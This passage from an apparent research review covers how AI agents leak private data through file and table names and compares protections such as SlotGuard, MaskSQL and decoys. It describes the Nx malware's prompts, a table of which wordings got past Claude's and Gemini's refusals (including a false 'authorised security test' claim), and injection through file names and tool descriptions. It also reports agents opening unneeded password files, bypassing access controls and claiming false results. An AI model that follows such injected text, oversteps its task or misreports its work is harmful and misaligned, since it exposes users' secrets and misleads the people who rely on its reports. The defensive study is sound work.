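The AI tool took part only in the third step. The malware's code used ordinary file commands to read and upload the files. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) reproduces that code.

The security company Wiz collected data on more than a thousand cases. Its *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the first wave exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 secrets that researchers confirmed were valid. In the second wave, the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. A third wave began on 31 August and exposed more than 500 repositories from one organisation.

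### How well the AI search worked

The AI search contributed little to this damage. About half the victims had at least one of the three tools, and many of those tools had expired credentials, had run out of credit or had other configuration problems. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Almost a quarter of Gemini's searches failed because the tool could work only in the current project folder. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

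Wiz found that the AI step obtained files in less than a quarter of cases. The more than 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 different valid secrets. Most of the secrets in the attack came from ordinary code that searched known locations. Wiz found no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, although the first version of the request covered wallet files.

The attacker changed the request several times during the two hours. McCarty tested four versions on a Mac.

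| What the request asked for | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Files with names typical of wallets and keys | Refused every time | Worked every time and listed 37,810 files |
| Text files, supposedly for an authorised security test | Worked every time and listed 181,071 files | Worked half the time and once listed about 408,000 files |
| Text and configuration files, with no reason given | Worked in 2 of 10 runs | Never worked |
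| Configuration files, excluding program code | Worked half the time and listed 89 files | Worked half the time |

These results come from one computer and, for most versions, only a few runs. They also conflict with Wiz's evidence from victims' computers, where the claim of a security test was linked to more refusals. The victims may have had different versions of the tools, and a model can respond differently to the same request.

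The tests suggest a trade-off for the attacker. A request that names wallets and private keys should produce a more useful list, but also makes the purpose obvious. Claude accepted a vaguer request and returned 181,071 paths, most of them probably worthless. The attacker could have sorted them by name, but the malware tried to upload every file on the list.

The attacker may not have needed a language model. The first request was mainly a list of folders and name patterns, and Gemini carried it out with a standard file-search command that the malware could have run itself. Wiz suggests that using AI makes malware more flexible but less reliable, and may help it avoid detection. In Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), McCarty compares this use of AI to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted software already on a computer and so attract less suspicion.

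### Why a request for names can look harmless

Coding tools routinely list files to navigate a project. Three of the four requests also told the tool not to read the files, though two of those allowed it to check whether a file was plain text. A user who saw such a request might reasonably have thought it safe. A filter that searched the tool's output for passwords would have found only paths.

The danger came from combining the list with other software that could read files. Reference-passing designs divide the work in a similar way, but they use trusted code to handle the contents, while the Nx attack used the attacker's code.

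Whether a list is dangerous therefore depends on what else the attacker can do. Some goals require only the names, but others require permission to read or change the files.

| What the attacker wants | Is a listing enough? |
|---|---|
| To learn which cloud service or wallet somebody uses | Usually, because programs create folders with recognisable names |
| To learn that a company may dismiss Bob | Often, if someone has named a file `layoff_bob.pdf` |
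| To choose which of 10,000 files to steal first | Yes, if the names are informative |
| To log in with a stored password | No, the attacker must read the file |
| To take money from a wallet | No, the attacker needs the key and often a password too |
| To expose a private repository | No, the attacker needs a token with permission to change it |

The malware already had the developer's permission to read files, so a list saved it time without giving it new access. An agent behind a gateway might be able to list documents but not read them. Someone who hijacked that agent would learn whatever the names reveal and which references to ask for or try to have sent elsewhere, but would still need the gateway to release the contents.

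An attacker can find some files without a list. npm keeps its tokens in `.npmrc` in the user's home folder, and private SSH keys, which give access to remote computers, are often in a file called `id_rsa`. The Nx malware read `.npmrc` directly. Lists are more useful for finding files that people named themselves.

### From developers' computers to whole networks

Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* lists Nx among several programs that call a language model while they run. Ukraine's computer emergency response team described another, LameHug, in July 2025. LameHug prompted a hosted model to write commands that collected details of the computer and copied office documents. It had to contact the service that hosted the model, but it didn't need an AI tool installed on the computer.

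Attackers now also target AI tools, because these tools need credentials of their own. Most of the valid secrets that Wiz found in the files from the Nx AI search were for cloud platforms and AI services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and LangSmith. A thief can use a stolen AI key to run models at the owner's expense. A LangSmith key may reveal more, because developers use LangSmith to record what their agents do. It could give access to transcripts containing tool names, schemas and user requests. Some of the scanners in Santander Pelaez's logs were looking for settings files that can hold such keys.

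In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company. In one successful intrusion, Claude found internal services, mapped the network and picked out valuable systems such as databases.

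Names and addresses helped Claude decide where to look, but to steal the data it also had to find weaknesses, obtain working credentials and query the databases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. It also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

### Agents that explore without an attacker

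An agent may open unnecessary files even when nobody is trying to misuse it, as Zhang and colleagues found with PrivacyPeek, their June 2026 benchmark. In each of its 1,182 cases, an agent gets an ordinary request and the same eight tools. One tool lists files, and another shows a file's properties without opening it. The researchers decided beforehand what data each task needed, then checked whether the agent's tools returned any sensitive data beyond that.

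Llama-3.2-3B took unnecessary data least often, in 6.77 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 most often, in 51.95 percent. Models that completed more tasks generally also took more unnecessary data (rank correlation 0.82 across the ten models). GPT-5.1 was an exception, completing almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (about 86 percent) but taking unnecessary data in only 20.56 percent of cases. Stronger models have since replaced all ten, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

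In one case, the user asked Claude Sonnet 4 to email a colleague about a project. The task needed only the user's mailbox, but the agent also opened `private_server_information_and_passwords.json` and read a server's identifier, its internal network address and an administrator's password. It didn't include them in its answer, so a check of that answer would have missed the problem. When the researchers asked a follow-up question about the file, the agent revealed all three.

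Zhang and colleagues say the agent opened the file because of its name. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the task with a neutral name to see whether the agent would leave the file alone. PrivacyPeek has 217 cases in which the unnecessary file has an ordinary name and 158 in which its name suggests something sensitive, but the published rates don't separate these groups.

Even separate rates for the two groups wouldn't settle the question, because the groups differ in content as well as name. Under the benchmark's rules, every file with a sensitive name must contain a credential, and no file in the ordinary group may contain one. A better test would change only the file's name.

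Warnings inside the data didn't reliably protect it. In 44 cases, the sensitive text carried a label marking it confidential and prohibiting disclosure. After each task, the researchers turned off the agent's tools and asked a question designed to draw out the sensitive information. Five of the ten models disclosed it at least 3 percentage points more often in the labelled cases than in the others, and three disclosed it at least 3 points less often.

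This doesn't show that the labels caused more disclosure, because the labelled cases were different tasks, not labelled copies of the same ones. Each case also changes a model's rate by about 2.3 points, so the largest increase, 10.56 points for Qwen3-4B, amounts to about five cases and could be chance. A label inside a file also comes too late to stop an agent from opening it.

Clearer instructions helped somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues told five of the agents which kinds of unnecessary data to avoid, the rate fell from 48.22 to 36.47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.56 to 11.77 percent for GPT-5.1.

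Errors can also lead an agent to look elsewhere. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and introduced errors such as a missing file or an unavailable web page. Of 2,000 runs, 64.85 percent included at least one action that a language model classified as unsafe and of medium or high severity. These actions included bypassing access controls and making false claims, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents did reconnaissance.

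The missing-file test is closer to reconnaissance. The researchers ran four agent programs with GPT-5, each 18 times. In 53 of the 72 runs, the agent accessed local files outside its task, and in 29 it disclosed private content. When a script was missing software it needed, the agents accessed unrelated files in only 3 of 72 runs. An agent that can't find a file has a reason to look for similar names, but it can try to install missing software.

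In an early trial, Jha and colleagues asked an agent to read a `.txt` file on a researcher's website, but the file didn't exist. The agent guessed other addresses on the site, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every `.txt` file in it. It chose these files by their extension, with no evidence that any of them was the one the user wanted. One was a published AI safety test that included requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

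### Instructions inside names

An attacker who controls file names can put instructions in them, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned. A planner that never reads an email may still see the names of its attachments. Most Linux file systems allow names of up to 255 bytes, enough for a sentence or two telling the planner to send the attachments to another address. An attacker might also put instructions in the title of a calendar event, a spreadsheet column heading or the name of a shared folder.

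The Nx attack itself started when the attacker submitted a proposed code change with computer commands in its title. One of Nx's automated checks was supposed to verify the title's format, but a programming mistake made the server run the commands. No language model was involved in this step. Programmers can prevent this mistake by making software always handle titles as plain text, but language models have no equally reliable safeguard.

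An attacker can write more in a tool's description than in its name, and descriptions are meant to tell the model how to behave. In February 2026, the security company Socket described a worm that spread through npm packages and added a malicious tool server to the settings of AI coding assistants. The tools had harmless-sounding names, but their descriptions told the assistant to collect SSH keys and other credentials before using the tools.

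Hiding tool results behind references doesn't stop this attack, because the planner needs to read tool descriptions to choose a tool, and the proof for FIDES doesn't cover descriptions that an attacker wrote. Reference names can cause a similar problem. FIDES builds some variable names from the data, as it did with the hotel reviews, so an attacker who could choose a hotel's name might get text to the planner.

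An attacker who gets an instruction to the planner still needs the planner to follow it, and the planner can use only the tools and references it has. It can't include the text of a password it has never read in a message, but it may be able to attach the reference for the password file. The gateway would then send the real file unless a policy check stopped it.

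## Which protections hide names as well, and what do they cost?

A planner choosing among 40 tables relies mainly on their names, so hiding the names removes information it needs to plan. When the model in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* was given no table or column names, nearly all its database queries failed because they used names that didn't exist. For example, it might write `ORDERDATE` when the column was named `O_ORDERDATE`.

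A name gives a planner an exact string that a tool will accept and a clue to what the named item contains. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, a study of how to evaluate tools rather than of privacy. They replaced every table and column name in 30 databases with a meaningless code, such as `t_8e107` or `c_06e4c`, but kept the business vocabulary their agent works from, which describes each table and column in ordinary terms.

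Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 87.4 percent of questions correctly with a tool that looked up the code for each term, compared with 88.4 percent under the original names. Without the tool, it had to guess the codes, and its success rate fell from 76.8 to 22.2 percent. The remaining successes came from sample queries in the documentation that contained some of the codes.

A planner can therefore use meaningless names if it can find out what they stand for. But this experiment sent the business terms to the model's provider, which could learn as much from them as from the original names. To protect names from the provider, a system has to withhold some of their meaning too. SlotGuard does this by keeping only part of each file path. MaskSQL has a small local model match the user's words to the database before either reaches a remote model.

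### Rewriting file paths

Xia and Park designed SlotGuard for users who trust their own computer but don't want a model provider to keep their private names and passwords. It runs on the user's side and works in six steps:

1. Rules search each message for known root folders, email addresses, computer names and credentials. A small local language model can suggest other sensitive names, such as those of customers. SlotGuard accepts a suggestion only if the exact text appears in the message and its type is one that the task allows.
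2. SlotGuard computes an ID for each private name from the name itself, its type and a secret key that changes every session. The same name keeps its ID within a session but gets a new one in the next.
3. For a path, it replaces the root folder, removes sensitive parts and keeps a harmless ending. `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`.
4. It replaces each password or key with a fake one in the same format, so that a command or web address containing it still has valid syntax.
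5. It records links between a hidden value and later appearances of it, such as a password split into two parts or embedded in a longer string.
6. When the model requests a tool call, local software checks that each stand-in exists, has the right type and points inside the permitted folders. It then inserts the real values without adding them to the transcript.

Xia and Park tested SlotGuard's path rewriting on 30 artificial sessions containing 9,229 paths. It removed all 20,814 characters they had marked as sensitive, kept the file extension in 93.6 percent of the paths, and restored every path correctly.

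They then gave four models 200 tasks under different kinds of protection.

| Model | No protection | Generic redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic redaction was unlikely to do well, because if two files both appear as `PATH`, the model can't specify which one to use. Typed placeholders are a fairer comparison, because each has a label and its own ID, and software can turn it back into the original. They still did much worse than SlotGuard, probably because they don't look like paths and lack useful details such as the folder and file type.

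A smaller trial supports this explanation. The model completed all 12 tasks without protection, ten with SlotGuard, and only six when Xia and Park stopped SlotGuard from keeping the ends of paths. Measured privacy stayed the same, but the measure counts only the characters they had marked as sensitive, so it doesn't include anything that someone might infer from the parts SlotGuard keeps.

The rewritten path in step 3 hides Alice, Acme, Bob and the layoff from the provider, but it still reveals that somebody has a sensitive PDF in a legal folder. The label `SENSITIVE_DOC` could help an attacker who has hijacked the agent, because it marks a file worth stealing. A plain `DOC` label would avoid this. Xia and Park measured how often labels reveal the type of a hidden credential, but not what file labels reveal.

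Retained folder names can also link sessions. If an unusual name such as `project_heron` appears in two sessions, the provider can guess that they belong to the same user or company, even though the IDs have changed. Xia and Park acknowledge that new keys don't prevent this.

The result of zero sensitive characters also depends on artificial data. In real transcripts, nobody marks the sensitive names in advance, and SlotGuard's rules alone miss many of them. The local model finds more but typically took 742 milliseconds, compared with about 0.014 milliseconds to rewrite a message with the rules. In another test, SlotGuard handled 23 of 24 difficult inputs safely but missed `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, a common location for an administrator's private key.

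Xia and Park also made 160 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates office work. The success rate was 87.5 to 95 percent with SlotGuard, depending on the model, and 27 to 37 percent with typed placeholders. The tasks checked only whether the model chose the right file, and they reused 40 files under different root folders. They don't show whether an agent could finish a long task with rewritten paths.

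### Masking a schema and a question

MaskSQL, by Abedini and colleagues, hides the names in a request such as the doctor's question about HIV-positive patients. Software on the hospital's side first discards tables and columns that seem irrelevant. A small local model then matches words in the question to the tables, columns and values they refer to, such as "admit" to the `Admissions` table.

The local software replaces the names and values with symbols and sends the remote model the question "How many T1 did the V1 T3 with C3 as V2?", the masked schema, and a note linking V1 and V2 to their columns. The remote model writes a query in these symbols and checks it for mistakes. The local software then restores the names from a stored list and runs the query. Finally, the local model uses the result to repair any remaining errors.

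Abedini and colleagues tested this on 300 difficult questions from BIRD, using GPT-4.1 as the remote model and Qwen2.5-7B as the local one.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the real names | 75.66% |
| MaskSQL, hiding only people's names, occupations and locations | 62.66% |
| MaskSQL, hiding all names and values | 55.66% |
| Best method using only a small local model | 50.66% |
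| Qwen2.5-7B with a simple prompt | 34.33% |

Full masking therefore lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with giving GPT-4.1 the real names. It answered only 15 more of the 300 questions correctly than the best local method, a difference that could be chance. Much of its accuracy came from the last repair step, without which it fell to 35.33 percent.

On average, MaskSQL hid 61.36 percent of the sensitive words in a question, so the provider would have read the other 39 percent. Software can replace every name in the schema, but it can hide a word in the question only if the local model recognises it as sensitive.

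Abedini and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to guess the hidden words from the masked question and schema. It guessed 24.53 percent of them correctly. Combining these averages suggests that the provider could read or guess roughly 54 percent of the sensitive words. The leak may be larger, because only exact matches counted, and a guess of "clinic" for "hospital" would have scored nothing. With perfect masking, GPT-4.1 still recovered about 14 percent of the words.

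The looser policy raised accuracy by 7 points but hid far fewer sensitive words. It would probably leave `hiv_status` visible, since that isn't a person's name, an occupation or a location. Under either policy, the provider sees data types, the links between tables and the structure of the question. The provider might guess that a column with a small set of values records a medical result, especially if other words in the question refer to patients.

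### Missing a field or hiding too many

SlotGuard, MaskSQL and SecureClaw's gateway can hide only what they detect. When Ma and Schmid made the gateway miss protected fields at random, leaks rose with the miss rate.

| Protected fields missed | Attacked scenarios with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 3.63% |
| 5% | 8.87% |
| 10% | 13.10% |
| 20% | 17.14% |

These figures count only values that appeared in the agent's final answer, its messages to other agents or shared memory. The model's provider could have received many more. The scenarios average about 45 protected fields each. If each had exactly 45, a 1 percent miss rate would leave at least one field unprotected in about 36 percent of scenarios (1 − 0.99^45). Most of the missed values evidently never reached the three places the test checked, but the agent may still have sent some of them to its model.

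The agent still completed about 82 percent of its tasks when the gateway hid harmless fields as well, whatever share of those fields it hid.

Ma and Schmid also tested a cautious fallback that chooses which fields to protect from the schema alone. It leaked nothing in 996 scenarios, and the agent completed 85.9 percent of its tasks, slightly more than in the other tests. That difference may not mean much, because these were separate runs on a hosted model. The result supports hiding a field's value when in doubt.

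Applying the same advice to names might make the planner less effective. In these tests, the planner could choose the right reference because it could still see what each hidden field was called. If the gateway had hidden harmless names too, the planner would have had less information for that choice.

### Listing only what a task needs

Showing fewer names can protect privacy without making the remaining names harder to understand. *SAL* selects tables by counting how many words in the question match each one, then adds tables that are often used with them. It sends the whole schema only when a question seems to need several tables and few tables match. This worked about as well as a fixed, handwritten description of the schema, which led to correct answers for 62.0 percent of questions. But the database had only eight tables, so there were few to leave out.

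Khoeurn and colleagues compared three ways of showing real column names to Gemini, using databases with their original names.

| What the agent could see | Columns seen per task | Correct answers | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The schema in its instructions | 44.3 | 84.0% | 11,500 |
| All columns of the tables it asked about | 28.4 | 86.4% | 12,400 |
| Only the columns it asked about | 19.7 | 88.4% | 24,700 |

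Showing fewer columns didn't reduce accuracy, though the agent needed more calls and about twice as many tokens. The improvement from the second row to the third could be due to chance. On a set of larger databases, the same change raised accuracy from 78.2 to 83.1 percent, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A much weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, seemed to do better when it saw whole tables, perhaps because it was worse at requesting the right columns.

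These results don't directly measure privacy, because the agent could always read the full business vocabulary. It also chose which columns to look up, so an attacker who controlled it could have requested them all. To keep names from a hijacked agent, trusted software has to choose the columns or limit them to those the current user may see.

Short lists protect less over time. A provider that receives three relevant tables with each question may eventually collect the whole schema. It also learns which tables people use together and for what.

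### Giving things neutral names

A hospital could hide what a column records by renaming `hiv_status` to `c_06e4c`, but database researchers recommend descriptive names to improve accuracy. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) proposes replacing unclear table and column names with more descriptive ones, though it also favours showing only the relevant part of a schema. *EGREFINE* (2026) uses a language model to find column names that could confuse another model, including abbreviations, single-letter codes and generic words. In one example, a toxicology database's `label` column records whether a substance causes cancer. The name reveals almost nothing, which is good for privacy but could easily lead a model to overlook the column.

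Trusted software could keep the descriptive names in the database and translate them into codes before they reach the model. Keeping those names would also help the gateway, since a detector that relies on field names couldn't recognise `c_06e4c` as sensitive. The codes would hide the names' meaning only if the remote model didn't receive a glossary, so a local component would have to match the user's words to the codes, as in MaskSQL.

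Old names can also survive in documentation. When Khoeurn and colleagues first replaced the names in their databases, 213 of 2,312 descriptions still contained the originals. These would have revealed part of what the renaming was meant to hide, and the agent sometimes used them in its queries by mistake.

### Decoys that raise an alarm

A decoy is a fake file, tool or password that nobody should have a reason to use. It can reveal that an attacker is choosing targets by name, but it doesn't hide the real names. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) added three fake tools to an agent's list, including `export_all_user_data` and `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`. It also planted five fake credentials and checked the agent's real tool calls against lists of approved recipients, accounts and web addresses.

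Together, these measures caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs. Rassul and Rashid also report catching all 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini. That second result is hard to interpret because another comparison in the same paper shows no successful attacks on GPT-5-mini.

The decoys raised few of the alarms. In 512 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini, the fake tools raised 15 and the approved lists raised 120. The fake credentials raised none in the standard tests, because the agents never opened the places where they were stored. Fake tools also cannot detect an attacker who steals an email with the real email tool.

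*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) found that a decoy's position matters. In two early runs, a small model attacked a mock records service that leaked a real key on a debugging page. The service also had decoys elsewhere, such as a backup file containing a fake key. The model found the real key and exported the records in six requests, without touching a decoy.

Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on the debugging page with a fake one. An even smaller model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions, and the system cut off its access each time. The model exported no records in any of the 20 sessions, but removing the page also prevented every export. The fake key helped detect the attacker but gave the records no measurable extra protection.

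*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) presents a detector with fake tools such as `admin_shell` and treats any call to them as certain evidence of an attack. This may be too confident, because in one of Ghifiardi's trials a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the fake one it found on the debugging page and lost its access. Agents that open unnecessary files in ordinary use, like those in PrivacyPeek, would probably open decoy files too. A short suspension is therefore safer than a permanent ban.

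Attackers may also learn to avoid decoys. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an attacking agent identified 97 percent of a set of open-source decoy systems when its instructions included clues for spotting them, and 19 percent without the clues. These were whole fake systems, so the rates may not apply to a single fake file in a real folder.

### Running the planner locally

If the planner runs on a company's own computers, no outside model provider receives the names. The main drawbacks are the hardware required and, with smaller models, lower accuracy. Khoeurn and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with two open Qwen models running on a pair of NVIDIA L4 graphics cards. When the agents could look up individual columns, Gemini answered 88.4 percent of questions correctly on the smaller databases, compared with 64.2 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 20.7 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. Larger open models could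 narrow the gap but would need more powerful hardware.

Even with a local planner, an attacker can hijack the agent and read the same names. Other observers can also see the agent's web requests once they leave the company's network.

### Comparing the protections

Defences can interfere much less with an agent's work if they leave names visible. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, checks everything an agent writes or shares for protected records. Agents using it completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best alternative. But FlowSeal isn't designed to address traffic analysis or malicious tool descriptions, and the model still sees every name.

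The table shows which observers each measure can hinder. A user can only ask the agent questions, and a watcher sees network traffic or a website's logs.

| Protection | Model provider | Attacker steering the agent | User | Watcher | Main cost | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotGuard's rewritten paths | Partly | Slightly | No | No | 0 to 16.7 points of task success in tests | Some folders, file types and labels |
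| MaskSQL | Partly | No | No | No | 20 points of accuracy with full masking | Missed words, data types and table links |
| Hiding values in doubtful fields | Values only | Values only | Values only | No | Little in SecureClaw's tests | Field names and types |
| Listing only what a task needs | Partly | If trusted software controls the list | If the list follows permissions | No | More calls, or a missing table | Relevant names, and more of the schema over time |
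| Neutral names | If meanings stay local | If the agent can't look up meanings | If replies don't restore the names | No | Large loss of accuracy without a lookup | Types, links and old documentation |
| Decoys | No | Detects some attacks | Detects some attacks | No | False alarms and upkeep | All the real names |
| Local planner | Yes | No | No | No | Hardware, and about 24 points of accuracy with Qwen3.5-27B | Everything inside the agent, and its outside requests |
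| Fresh random references | Partly | Partly | No | No | The planner can't match equal values | Names, types and order of calls |
| Tracking decisions that depend on secrets | No | Limits leaks through actions | Limits leaks through replies | Limits leaks through actions | Some legitimate actions fail | Names in the transcript |
| Padding traffic | No | No | No | Partly | More data or delay | Domains, and timing unless the service also hides it |
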